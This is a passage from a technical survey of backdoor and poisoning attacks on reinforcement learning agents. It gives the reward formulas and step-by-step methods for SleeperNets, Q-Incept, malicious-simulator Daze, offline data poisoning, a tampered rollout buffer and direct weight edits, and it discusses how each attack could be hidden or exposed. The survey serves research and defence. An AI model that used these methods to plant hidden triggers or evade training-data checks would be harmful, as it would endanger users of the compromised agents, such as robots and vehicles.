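
where E averages over the agent's choice of action and the states that may follow. The future cancels, and what remains is the probability that the policy chooses a⁺. An agent that maximizes its return in triggered states must make this probability 1.

For the merging driver, the altered reward is 0 − 8 = −8 for merging left and 1 + 2 = 3 for merging right. The later rewards are worth 8 after merging left and −2 after merging right, so the totals are 0 and 1. Merging right is therefore the better choice for the agent, even if it is disastrous on the road. The attacker achieves this without having to find a suitable c.

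This alone would spoil ordinary driving. A triggered state now has a value between 0 and 1, whatever the traffic looks like, and that value would feed back into the states before it. If an excellent manoeuvre happened to lead to a triggered state, the agent would learn that the manoeuvre was nearly worthless. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward on the step that leads from an ordinary state s into a triggered state δ(s′):

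R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′)

Here R is the unaltered reward. The agent adds γV(δ(s′)) for the state it enters, which cancels the middle term. This leaves R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), the same value the agent would have received without the trigger.

It follows that every policy has the same value in ordinary states as it would without poisoning. Let D(s) be the difference between a policy's values with and without poisoning. The original rewards cancel, so D(s) equals the discount factor γ times the average of D over the next states. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so the largest difference is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest difference must be zero.

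The attack now works as intended in both small tasks. The surviving agent gets 1 for a⁺ and 0 for the alternative, because the attack subtracts the whole value of survival. The slow route has lost its bonus because entering a triggered state no longer changes the agent's return.

Rathbun and colleagues state the result as two theorems about the poisoned task:

- A policy is optimal in all triggered states if and only if it chooses a⁺ there with probability 1.
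- A policy is optimal in all ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An optimal policy for the poisoned task therefore fully achieves the attacker's two aims, success and stealth. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, since otherwise one state would need two different rewards. They also assume that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, and that the attacker knows V exactly. Rathbun and colleagues report that attacks can still work when triggered states occur naturally, as long as these states are rare in training.

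The theorems describe optimal policies, but training produces a network that has seen only a finite number of steps. Because the rewards contain V, they also change whenever the policy changes, so the agent's objective keeps shifting during training. The theorems explain why the attack should work if training goes well, but they don't give a success rate for a particular training run.

### Waiting until the episode is over

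The attacker needs an estimate of V(s′), which depends on rewards the agent has not yet received. TrojDRL and BadRL use an inner-loop attacker, who must decide at each step whether to add the trigger and what reward to give before the next step happens. SleeperNets uses an outer-loop attacker, who lets the agent complete an episode undisturbed and then alters the record before the algorithm learns from it.

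With the whole episode on record, the estimate is simple arithmetic:

V̂(s_t) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The estimate sums the discounted rewards to the end of the episode. If a driver received rewards of 0, 2 and 4 from some state onwards and the episode then ended, the estimate with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 would be 0 + 1.9 + 3.61 = 5.51. An estimate from a single episode may be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many episodes. Many ordinary learning algorithms use the same kind of estimate.

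The attacker then picks a random fraction β of the steps in the episode, adds the trigger to their observations and sets their rewards to

±c − αγV̂(s_{t+1})

with +c for a⁺ and −c otherwise. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before each of them, to play the part of the entry correction. The weight α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the future to subtract. A high α makes the attack stronger but may make the altered rewards harder for a neural network to learn. The actions stay as they were, and the agent chose them without having observed the trigger.

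How much access this takes is debatable. The first version of *SleeperNets* held that inner-loop and outer-loop attackers need the same access to the training process. In the published version, Rathbun and colleagues specify that an inner-loop attacker needs access to both the environment and the training system at every step, while an outer-loop attacker needs direct control over the training process. They defend this as realistic by citing 5,175 breaches in a 2024 report from the telecoms company Verizon, but that count doesn't measure how often intruders reach a training run. The group's later work on malicious simulators is more skeptical, describing outer-loop attacks as often requiring malware that can read and change the training machine's memory. A tampered simulator, the case that TrojDRL's weak attack covers, would not give an attacker that access.

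### How SleeperNets performed

Rathbun and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on six tasks. These were Breakout, Q*bert, Bitcoin trading and three driving tasks: highway merging, a car-racing game, and a simulated robot car that drives to a goal around obstacles. The budgets for β ranged from 0.005% of observations in Bitcoin trading to 0.5% in the driving tasks. In image-based tasks, the trigger was a small checkerboard. For the robot car, it was a set of distance readings showing four vases around the vehicle, although the environment contained only one.

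The table gives the attack success rate and then the benign return ratio, both in per cent and averaged over three training runs.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Safety Car | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Bitcoin trading | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |
| Car Racing | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
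| Breakout | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
| Q*bert | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |

The two rival attacks are restricted versions of the originals. TrojDRL-W, the weak variant, can't override actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger instead of an optimized one. Rathbun and colleagues reasonably wanted to compare the reward rules under similar access, but the table doesn't rank the attacks at full strength. BadRL-M's 0.2% on Highway Merge is also due to its targeting only the most damaging states, which it detected so rarely in this task that it used far less than its budget.

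Rathbun and colleagues gave the rival attacks a fair choice of c. For each task, they tried one value near the lowest at which the rivals had any success and one near the highest that left ordinary performance intact, then reported the better result. On Highway Merge, TrojDRL-W needed c = 40 to reach even 57.2% success, which fits the argument that a reward of ±1 can't outweigh the reward the agent loses by merging.

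Subtracting the future return may not explain every 100% in the table. The Highway Merge figure appears to come from runs with α = 0 and c at 30 or 40, in which triggered steps earned fixed rewards with nothing subtracted. If so, the gain over TrojDRL-W must come from the other differences, which are correcting the reward on entry and altering episodes after they finish. Car Racing gives much better evidence that the subtraction helps. With c = 10, the success rate rose from 22.3% at α = 0 to 73.7% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1.

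The 100% figures also come from the best setting for each task. In one weaker setting on Highway Merge, the average success rate was 33.5% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, about what would result if one of three runs succeeded completely and the others failed. The amount of poison still mattered. With c = 40 on the same task, SleeperNets succeeded 1.1% of the time at β = 0.1% and 95.1% at β = 0.25%. At β = 5%, the success rate was 99.9%, but the benign return ratio fell to 77.4%.

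Once the backdoor works, the attacker can stop poisoning for a while. Rathbun and colleagues let all three attacks skip poisoning whenever the current success rate was 100%. SleeperNets reached 100% early in most tasks, and its actual poisoning rate fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. An owner who inspected random samples of the training data would be unlikely to find a poisoned step.

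All six tasks had a short list of possible actions, and this restriction matters. When Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets again in 2026, it still succeeded 100% of the time on four Atari games. On three simulated robots with continuous actions, however, an extended version that based the reward on the distance from a⁺ succeeded between 0% and 7.5% of the time. A similar extension of TrojDRL succeeded between 20.3% and 65.5% of the time.

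Ma and colleagues give a plausible reason for failures of this kind. The attacker can reward a⁺ only when the agent picks it, which often happens by chance if the agent chooses from four actions but almost never if it sets several motors to precise values. They therefore overwrote some of the recorded actions with values close to a⁺. On three simulated robots, the attack's success rate was 88.8% with this step and 42.1% without it. The claim by Rathbun and colleagues in *SleeperNets* that an attacker does not need to manipulate actions seems to hold only when the agent has few actions to choose from.

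The size of the altered rewards is another weakness. The attack subtracts V(s′), which can be very large in a long task, from a single reward. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from −5 to +6 in Q*bert, where unaltered rewards lie between 0 and 1.

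## Implanting a backdoor with bounded rewards or no access to rewards

Rewards of −5 and +6 are easy to spot in a game whose rewards range from 0 to 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed interval or rescale them before learning, which can erase most of the attacker's signal. Rathbun and colleagues describe a simple check that flags any reward outside the range the task can produce. It raises no false alarms, because untampered rewards always fall within that range.

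Reward bounds have to match the range of rewards the task can produce. Clipping rewards to the interval from −1 to 1 would not change TrojDRL's poisoned rewards of ±1, but unpoisoned rewards in Q*bert are never negative, so a lower bound of 0 would rule out the −1.

### Why the largest permitted reward may be too small

Suppose that every reward must lie between 0 and 1. In the start state, a⁺ ends the episode with no reward, while another action pays nothing at first and then leads to a state that pays 1 at every step for ever. The other action is worth

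γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is 99 at γ = 0.99. When the trigger is present, the attacker can pay at most 1 for a⁺ and can't reduce the first reward for the other action below the 0 it already pays. The agent therefore compares 1 with 99 and ignores the trigger. The same happens at any γ above 1/2, whether the attacker uses the static rewards of TrojDRL or the dynamic ones of SleeperNets.

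Forcing the agent to take a⁺ during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't change this comparison. It changes how often the agent takes a⁺ but not what happens after it, so the agent still learns that a⁺ is worth 1.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who want to replace the whole policy. They proved that with bounded rewards, changing only the rewards fails for some tasks and target policies, and so does changing only the actions. An attacker who changes both can impose any target policy on any sufficiently efficient learning algorithm. Whenever the agent picks an action other than the target policy's, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0.

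### Crediting the target action with a good outcome

Because the reward for a⁺ can't be made larger, Rathbun and colleagues change what a⁺ appears to lead to, a method they call adversarial inception. In their poisoned task, an agent that takes a⁺ in a triggered state moves to the next state as if it had taken the best available action. In the example, a⁺ now leads to the state that gives reward forever, so with a bonus of 1, a⁺ is worth 100, compared with 99 for the other action.

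The attacker can't make the real environment respond this way, but can falsify the record of what the agent did. Their attack, Q-Incept, uses an outer-loop attacker, who works on each episode after it ends:

1. The attacker notes the lowest and highest rewards that have occurred so far.
2. The attacker selects a fraction β of the steps, favouring those where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average.
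3. The attacker adds the trigger to the observation at each selected step. If the action was better than average, the attacker relabels it as a⁺. Otherwise the label stays the same.
4. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value if the recorded action is a⁺ and to the lowest if it is not. The attacker then adjusts the previous reward to offset this change, as far as the permitted range allows.

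Suppose the merging driver moves left and drives on safely. The altered record contains the trigger and the action "merge right", followed by the same safe drive. The agent learns that merging right works well when the trigger is in view. It never actually merged right at that moment, so the record contains no crash. Steps with bad actions are useful too, because the agent learns from them that actions other than a⁺ end badly in a triggered state.

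### What the guarantee covers

Rathbun and colleagues keep every reward inside the natural range and prove two theorems that resemble those for SleeperNets, under the same assumptions about triggered states. One theorem shows that a⁺ is always an optimal action in triggered states. The other, on ordinary states, is the same as for SleeperNets.

The first proof shows only that a⁺ is at least as good as every other action, so ties are possible. To keep ordinary behaviour unchanged, the attacker must offset any bonus for a⁺ by lowering the previous step's reward. If that reward is already at its minimum, it can't be lowered, so the bonus is zero. In the example, both actions would then be worth 99.

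Q-Incept avoids such ties by always using the highest and lowest rewards. The adjustment to the previous step's reward may then reach the limit of the range before it fully offsets the change, so the second theorem doesn't strictly cover the attack as implemented. Rathbun and colleagues report that the stronger rewards made the backdoor more reliable and that returns stayed similar.

The theory also assumes that the attacker knows which action is best. In practice, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's unaltered steps to estimate action values, using the standard DQN (deep Q-network) algorithm. Poisoning starts only after the first 4% to 10% of training because the early estimates are close to random.

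### Results with bounded rewards

Rathbun and colleagues tested three attacks on agents trained with PPO, keeping all altered rewards within the range of the original rewards. CAGE-2 is a simulated computer network that the agent must defend against intruders. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. β is given as a share of all training steps. The last column gives the Q-Incept agent's return without the trigger, with a clean agent's return in brackets.

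| Task | β | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Return (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100 | 55.6 | 22.5 | 18,381 (17,322) |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 392 (380) |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 583 (629) |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 461 (477) |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100 | 87.0 | 54.0 | 12.0 (12.0) |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −45.5 (−45.2) |
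| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 14.9 (15.2) |

The tasks differ in how much a single action matters. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm, so a small bonus is enough to make the agent prefer a⁺. In Frogger, one move down at the wrong time can end the attempt, and the two older attacks almost never worked at this poisoning rate.

Relabelling accounts for most of Q-Incept's advantage. When Rathbun and colleagues removed only that step on CAGE-2, the success rate stayed below 5%. With relabelling, the attack needed little poison in some tasks. On Q*bert, it succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poisoning rate (β) of 0.03%, but only 21.1% of the time at 0.01%.

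Highway Merge was much harder to attack, even when the attacker poisoned one training step in ten. Its rewards are all positive, so the attacker can't impose a real penalty, and a crash ends the episode at once. The agent also learns the task within 100,000 steps, which leaves the attacker little time to estimate action values. Success rose to 93.4% when Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained value network from the start, so poor estimates were a large part of the problem.

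The SleeperNets column probably understates what that attack could do with bounded rewards. Rathbun and colleagues ran it at full strength, so it subtracted the entire later return before clipping. In a task with rewards from 0 to 1, clipping then sets the reward to 0 for every action, including a⁺, whenever the discounted later return is 1 or more. A version that subtracted less might do better, although the example with 1 and 99 shows that no setting would work in every task.

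Q-Incept also slows training. On Q*bert it ran at 730 simulation steps per second, compared with 1,038 for SleeperNets and 987 for TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues expect that training the attacker's network in parallel would recover much of the lost speed.

### Punishing the agent with random actions

Q-Incept still has to read and rewrite the agent's stored episodes. The developer of a simulator such as MuJoCo or PyBullet, both widely used in robotics, usually can't do either. The developer doesn't see the rewards or know which task the user will train for.

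In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues present Daze, an attack that works within these limits. The malicious simulator behaves normally most of the time. With probability β, it adds the trigger to the state it returns, and what happens next depends on the agent's action:

- If the agent takes a⁺, or comes close enough when actions are continuous, the simulator doesn't execute the action. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again as if nothing had happened.
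- If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and executes random actions instead. During these steps it marks the observations, for example with visual noise, so that the agent can tell it has lost control.

With discrete actions, the random phase lasted eight steps in the main experiments. With continuous actions, it lasts longer the further the agent's action was from a⁺, so the agent benefits from choosing actions closer to a⁺ even before it reaches a⁺ itself.

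The attack assumes that acting at random is worse than acting competently. Let V(s) be the value of state s under a competent policy. In the triggered state δ(s), taking a⁺ is worth V(s), because the agent can then choose its action freely. Any other action is worth at most the average value of a random action in s. For the merging driver, with action values of 8 and −2, a⁺ is worth 8 and ignoring the trigger is worth at most 3. The penalty for ignoring the trigger comes from the user's own reward code, which correctly gives low rewards for erratic driving.

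In a triggered state, "merge right" never moves the car to the right during training, but it does after deployment. Daze thus has the same effect as Q-Incept's relabelling without access to the stored data.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy optimal in the poisoned task always takes a⁺ in triggered states and is also optimal in the original task. The second result follows from the first, because an agent that always takes a⁺ when triggered never loses control. They assume that for any policy no better than random in some state, another policy exists that is better everywhere. A task with two equally long routes to a destination would violate this assumption, but the attack should still work if random actions soon afterwards would reduce the agent's return. The implementation departs slightly from the theory, since an agent that takes a⁺ when triggered spends an extra step in the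 same state, and the user's code computes a reward for that step.

Daze differs from the attacks studied in earlier work that may seem to conflict with these theorems. Rakhsha and colleagues found that an attacker who changes only an environment's dynamics has a much harder problem than one who changes rewards, and sometimes can't succeed at all. Rangi and colleagues proved that changing only actions is not always enough. However, the attacker in their proof may not interfere when the agent already does what the attacker wants, a rule that keeps the total amount of interference small. Daze does interfere in that case, by cancelling a⁺ and giving the agent another choice. Its aim is also narrower, because it has to control behaviour only in triggered states, which the attacker creates.

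### How Daze performed

The table shows results for agents trained with PPO, averaged over five training runs. The first four tasks have discrete actions, and the others have continuous actions. "Random steps" is the share of training steps that the agent spent without control, in addition to β. A continuous action counts as a success if every component is within 0.2 of a⁺.

| Task | β | Random steps | Attack success | Return (clean) |
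|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 (17,322) |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 (380) |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 (629) |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 (477) |
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 (1,736) |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 (2,085) |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 (−5.4) |
| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 (238) |
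| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 (441) |

On the Atari games, Daze did nearly as well as attacks that can read and change rewards without limit. On the simulated robots Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, it did far better than the extended versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL. It's not clear why. Rathbun and colleagues credit the graded punishment with giving the agent a clearer signal, but the other two attacks also based their rewards on the distance from a⁺. Both were simple extensions of attacks designed for discrete actions, so a better-designed reward attack might do as well as Daze.

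The length of the random phase mattered more than the number of triggers. On Hopper, with β at 1%, success was 40.3% when the phase was one-eighth of its usual length and 95.6% when it was twice as long as usual. Raising β from 0.5% to 2% reduced success at three of the four lengths tested and barely changed it at the shortest.

The attack also works against algorithms other than PPO. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions, on the same three robots. It was less reliable against DQN on Breakout, with 74.1% success at β = 0.3% and 90.1% at 1%. A few random moves often do little harm in Breakout, which may weaken the punishment.

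In the three simulated-robot tasks, the trigger was an extra input that served no other purpose. Those results show that agents can learn the backdoor, but not that an attacker could easily present the trigger to a deployed agent. In the Intersection and Waiter tasks, the trigger was a visible object.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot must wait at a crossing until a second TurtleBot has passed. The agent receives the last eight images from a depth camera and sets the speed of its left and right wheels. Its reward includes +200 for reaching the other side, −100 for a collision and −5 for every step it spends in the crossing too early. The other robot pauses for a random time, then goes straight on or turns right, so the agent can't rely on a fixed delay.

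The target action was to move forward at full speed. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam that Rathbun and colleagues hung from the ceiling, in view of the camera. In the simulator, they had slightly varied the position, size and depth values of the same shape so that the agent would recognise the real object.

In simulation, SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze on this task, at 99.8%. But its average return fell to 159, with a standard deviation of 138, while the Daze agent kept a return of 227. An owner would probably notice the failed SleeperNets runs.

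The Daze policy then ran on the physical robots. It waited and crossed safely without the trigger, but accelerated and almost never turned when the trigger was present. In one video, the robot begins to stop for the other vehicle, then drives into it once the foam comes into view. In the Waiter task, a larger robot carrying a ball on a plate spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

These tests show that a backdoor can still work when a policy moves from a simulator to real sensors and motors. Its reliability is unclear because Rathbun and colleagues report videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, not a success rate over many trials. They also built the real course to match the simulated one closely, with plain walls to hide the background. A close match helps any policy transfer, with or without a backdoor.

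### Other attacks that leave rewards alone

Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning that needs no access to rewards, but at least two earlier papers complicate that claim. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can only add irrelevant features to the agent's observations, such as the picture on a roadside billboard. During training, the attacker used these features to teach a simulated robot arm false associations. Afterwards, the attacker used them to make the arm reach for a different target from the one it had trained on.

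The two attacks work for different reasons. Daze changes the task to make the backdoor part of the best policy, so a better learning algorithm should make the backdoor more reliable. Lu and colleagues prove that their attacker can't affect an agent that learns each state separately in a table, so their attack depends on how neural networks generalise from one state to another. Their attack also requires extensive training on the victim's task beforehand, whereas Daze needs no knowledge of the task. To find effective messages for one simple balancing task, their method trained more than eight million agents.

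*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether an attacker must read or change rewards. Its attacker supplies a policy that the victim's agent trains alongside, and it poisons the data only through permitted interactions with the environment. The paper reports a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted.

### Which checks would expose each attack

Each attack leaves evidence in the data it has to alter.

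| Attack | Must read | Must change | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL (weak) | The current action | Observations and rewards | Reward range, with tight bounds |
| SleeperNets | Whole episodes, including rewards | Stored observations and rewards | Reward range |
| Q-Incept | Whole episodes, including rewards | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Comparison with a separate log |
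| Daze | The current action | Observations and the actions the simulator executes | Code review, or replay in a trusted simulator |

A range check can't catch Q-Incept, but the attack leaves stored data that don't match what happened. If the environment runs on a separate machine that logs every action it receives, the relabelled actions will differ from that log. Recomputing rewards from the original states would also reveal steps where the attack wrongly set the reward to its maximum or minimum. The log has to be kept somewhere the attacker can't change it, since someone who can rewrite the agent's memory could probably rewrite a log on the same machine.

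Neither comparison would expose Daze if the simulator itself keeps the log, and its rewards are exactly what the user's code should produce. But the next state is inconsistent with the agent's action. After a⁺, the state stays the same except that the trigger disappears, even if the action should have moved the robot. In the random phase, the robot's movements don't match the commands. Someone with a second, trusted simulator could look for these mismatches by replaying the recorded actions from the same states.

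The attacker can hide these mismatches among legitimate ones. Developers often add random noise to observations and actions during training so that a policy works better in the real world, a practice called domain randomization. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise Daze as part of this randomization. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection isn't foolproof.

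A statistical test might still distinguish the attack from ordinary noise, which shouldn't depend on whether the agent has just taken one particular action. The Intersection agent trained for two million steps, about 20,000 of which contained the trigger. That is plenty of data for a tester who knows the trigger and a⁺, but a real tester would know neither and would have to search over both. Rathbun and colleagues leave such a detector to future work.

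## Backdoors from recorded data, software components and edited weights

Someone who publishes a dataset, maintains a software library or re-uploads a finished policy can plant a backdoor without intruding on the training run, whereas a malicious simulator has to run throughout training.

### Recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, such as driving logs, and can't try out actions during training. If the network overestimates the value of an action that no driver in the logs took, training won't correct the mistake. Many offline algorithms are therefore conservative, meaning that they favour actions that appear in the data.

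*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a well-known algorithm of this kind, CQL, which adds a penalty to the training objective. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) writes the penalty as the average over recorded states of

log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼data}[Q(s, a)]

The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, and the second is the average value of the actions recorded there. Reducing the penalty lowers high values for unrecorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that recorded actions are less affected because the algorithm must still predict their returns accurately.

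In the merging example, the action values are 8 for merging left and −2 for merging right. The penalty is almost 0 if the drivers in the logs merge left. It is about 10 if they merge right, and training then raises the value of merging right.

Conservatism can therefore strengthen or weaken a backdoor. Only the attacker's records contain the trigger, so if the network treats δ(s) as distinct from s, a⁺ is the normal action there and the penalty favors it. If the network treats δ(s) much like s, the many honest records of other actions in s also influence what it learns for δ(s), and the penalty discourages a⁺.

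Conservative algorithms can also be surprisingly insensitive to rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated hopping robot on rewards that were either all zero, random or reversed. The policies often outperformed the one that had collected the data. Li and colleagues attribute this to a conservative agent trying to stay in situations the data cover, which in many benchmarks means not falling over. An attacker who falsifies only the rewards may therefore achieve little. But a backdoor attacker also supplies the actions in triggered states, so an agent that stays close to the data does what the attacker wants.

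Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned data this way in *BAFFLE*. They first used an offline algorithm to train a policy to minimise the return. In a random 10% of the records, they then added the trigger, replaced the action with that policy's choice and set the reward to the dataset's 75th percentile. On three simulated robots and a driving task, a trigger lasting 20 steps cut returns by 47% to 65%, averaged over nine algorithms.

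CQL agents lost 49.5% on average, compared with 65.3% for the worst-affected algorithm. Only one algorithm lost less than CQL, and it had barely learned some of the tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conservatism, since several of the other algorithms are conservative too.

### Choosing which records to poison

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack specifically for conservative algorithms. It alters 5% of the recorded steps:

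1. The attacker trains a network on the clean dataset to estimate action values. For each record, the attacker computes the temporal-difference error, |r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|, which is the gap between the network's prediction and what the record implies. The attack uses the 5% of records with the largest errors, because they should influence learning most.
2. For the trigger, the attacker finds a state variable that normally varies with others and sets it to its 95th percentile, leaving the others unchanged. Each reading is plausible on its own, but the combination is rare.
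3. The attacker starts from the recorded action and changes it slightly in the direction that most reduces the estimated value. The result is a worse action that still resembles the data, so the penalty should affect it less.
4. The attacker gives the altered record a high reward.

The gradients shape the target action, not the trigger, so a⁺ differs from state to state.

The table gives returns for CQL agents. The first figure in each cell is for BAFFLE with β = 10%, as rerun by Zhao and colleagues, and the second is for CS-GBA with β = 5%.

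| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,402 / 3,430 | 1,336 / 452 | 3,234 / 3,166 | 2,175 / 1,791 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,695 / 4,726 | 2,944 / 2,873 | 3,814 / 3,669 | 4,576 / 4,371 |
| Hopper | 951 / 1,941 | 29 / 33 | 286 / 1,377 | 786 / 1,256 |

CS-GBA's clearest success is on Walker2d with a trigger every ten steps. In that setting, it reduced the returns of two other conservative algorithms, IQL and BCQ, to 141 and 372, compared with 511 and 1,081 for BAFFLE. However, its effect on Walker2d almost vanishes when the trigger appears half as often. On Hopper, BAFFLE damaged the CQL agent's ordinary performance so badly that an owner would probably reject the agent.

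CS-GBA's advantage with a continuous trigger is doubtful. When Zhao and colleagues reran BAFFLE on HalfCheetah, a CQL agent scored 4,576 points after a 20-step trigger. Gong and colleagues had reported 1,710 for the same dataset, algorithm and poisoning rate, far below the 4,371 for CS-GBA. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the table doesn't show which attack is stronger in that setting.

Zhao and colleagues report returns, not attack success rates, and don't show how a clean agent reacts to the trigger. However, the trigger alone is unlikely to explain the Walker2d agent's fall to 452, because when they poisoned randomly chosen records instead, the agent still earned 2,972 with the trigger appearing every ten steps. On HalfCheetah, poisoning random records already reduced the return to 3,310, so choosing the records carefully made much less difference.

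### A backdoor that appears after a deletion request

A contributor may be able to activate a backdoor by withdrawing data. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines BAFFLE-style poisoned recordings with camouflage recordings, which have the same trigger and high rewards but keep the original good actions. The policy learns opposite responses to the trigger from the two sets, so the backdoor is weak after training. The attacker then asks the data provider to delete the camouflage recordings and remove their influence from the policy.

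The tests covered three algorithms on Hopper and Walker2d, with a trigger lasting up to ten steps. The trigger lowered the score more after the deletion than before it in all six combinations of algorithm and task. For TD3+BC on Hopper, the drop grew from 173 points to 934. Deleting the same number of clean recordings instead increased it only to 244, so the loss of camouflage evidently mattered.

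The size of the effect is harder to judge. With BCQ on Walker2d, the drop in return caused by the trigger rose from −106 to 877, but the triggered return barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777. Most of the increase came from the agent performing better without the trigger. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already cut the return by 26% before any deletion, so the backdoor was not well hidden.

Wang and colleagues mostly simulated deletion by retraining from scratch. A faster approximate method also activated the backdoor in the three cases they tried. In five of the six combinations, poisoned and camouflage recordings together made up at most 10% of the episodes. The attack works only if the provider can identify each batch and will delete one batch while keeping another from the same contributor.

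### A compromised component

An attacker can also tamper with the code that handles training data. TrojanentRL, an attack from *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), replaces the rollout buffer, an ordinary piece of library code that stores an agent's recent steps until the learning algorithm uses them. The malicious version adds white pixels to a corner of some observations and changes the corresponding rewards to favour a⁺. It poisons 0.020% of samples in Pong and 0.025% in five other Atari games.

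The agent learns the backdoor much as it does under TrojDRL, but the attacker no longer needs to break into the owner's training machine. The owner installs the component, which already has access to the data it needs.

Retraining normally removes a backdoor stored in a policy's weights. TrojanentRL survives retraining because its malicious buffer also poisons the data for the new weights. Changing the network's architecture doesn't help either, because the buffer isn't part of the network. Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as robust against all defences that retrain or fine-tune the policy, but this is true only while the owner keeps using the malicious buffer. Retraining from scratch with a clean buffer would remove the backdoor.

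### Editing a finished policy

An attacker who obtains a trained policy can add a backdoor by training it a little further. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacks models related to the Decision Transformer, which predict the next action from recent states, actions and a desired future return. The attacker adds the trigger to one step in each training batch and trains the model to output a⁺ at that step, while also training it on unaltered data. The attacker optimises the trigger along with the model.

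This attack used 0.3% of the recorded trajectories. Its average success rate over six tasks and three model designs was 71.9%, and the benign return ratio was 91.4%. BAFFLE, with 10% of the data, succeeded 36.9% of the time on the same models. Changing the rewards made no visible difference, as expected for models that imitate recorded actions. The choice of a⁺ mattered far more. In preliminary tests on a walking robot, setting every motor to its limit worked at least 99% of the time, while setting every motor to zero worked 11% of the time.

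InfrectroRL, the second attack that Vyas and colleagues present, needs neither data nor further training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes a similar method for image classifiers. The attacker edits a few weights to create a path of neurons from the input to a⁺:

1. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer as a switch and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area.
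2. Each trigger pixel gets its highest possible value if its weight is positive and its lowest otherwise. No other pattern can give the switch a larger input.
3. The attacker adjusts the switch's bias so that the full trigger produces a small positive output λ.
4. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal. The last of them raises the score of a⁺ and lowers the scores of all other actions.

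If w_n is the weight of trigger pixel n, s_n its current value and Δ_n its value in the trigger, the switch's output is

max(0, λ − Σ_n |w_n (s_n − Δ_n)|)

Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels with value 1, every weight is 1 and λ is 0.1. On an image where these pixels are black, the sum is 9 and the switch stays at zero. On the exact trigger, the switch outputs 0.1. Three layers that each multiply the signal by 100 then raise it to 100,000, which is enough to override the rest of the network.

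The same strictness is a weakness outside a simulator. In this example, dimming the pixels by just over 1% would keep the switch from turning on. A larger λ would allow more variation but would also make ordinary images more likely to activate the backdoor.

### What the bound on clean performance covers

When the switch is silent, the policy behaves as if the neurons on the path had been removed. The attack therefore costs whatever those neurons used to contribute. Vyas and colleagues compare the clean policy π with a pruned version π_p and prove that

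|J(π) − J(π_p)| ≤ 2r_max [ γd / (1 − γ)² + B / (σ(1 − γ)) ]

where r_max is the largest reward, d limits how much the two policies' next-state distributions differ, σ is the spread of the policy's random actions, and B measures the strength of the connections that pruning removes. Weaker connections give a smaller bound.

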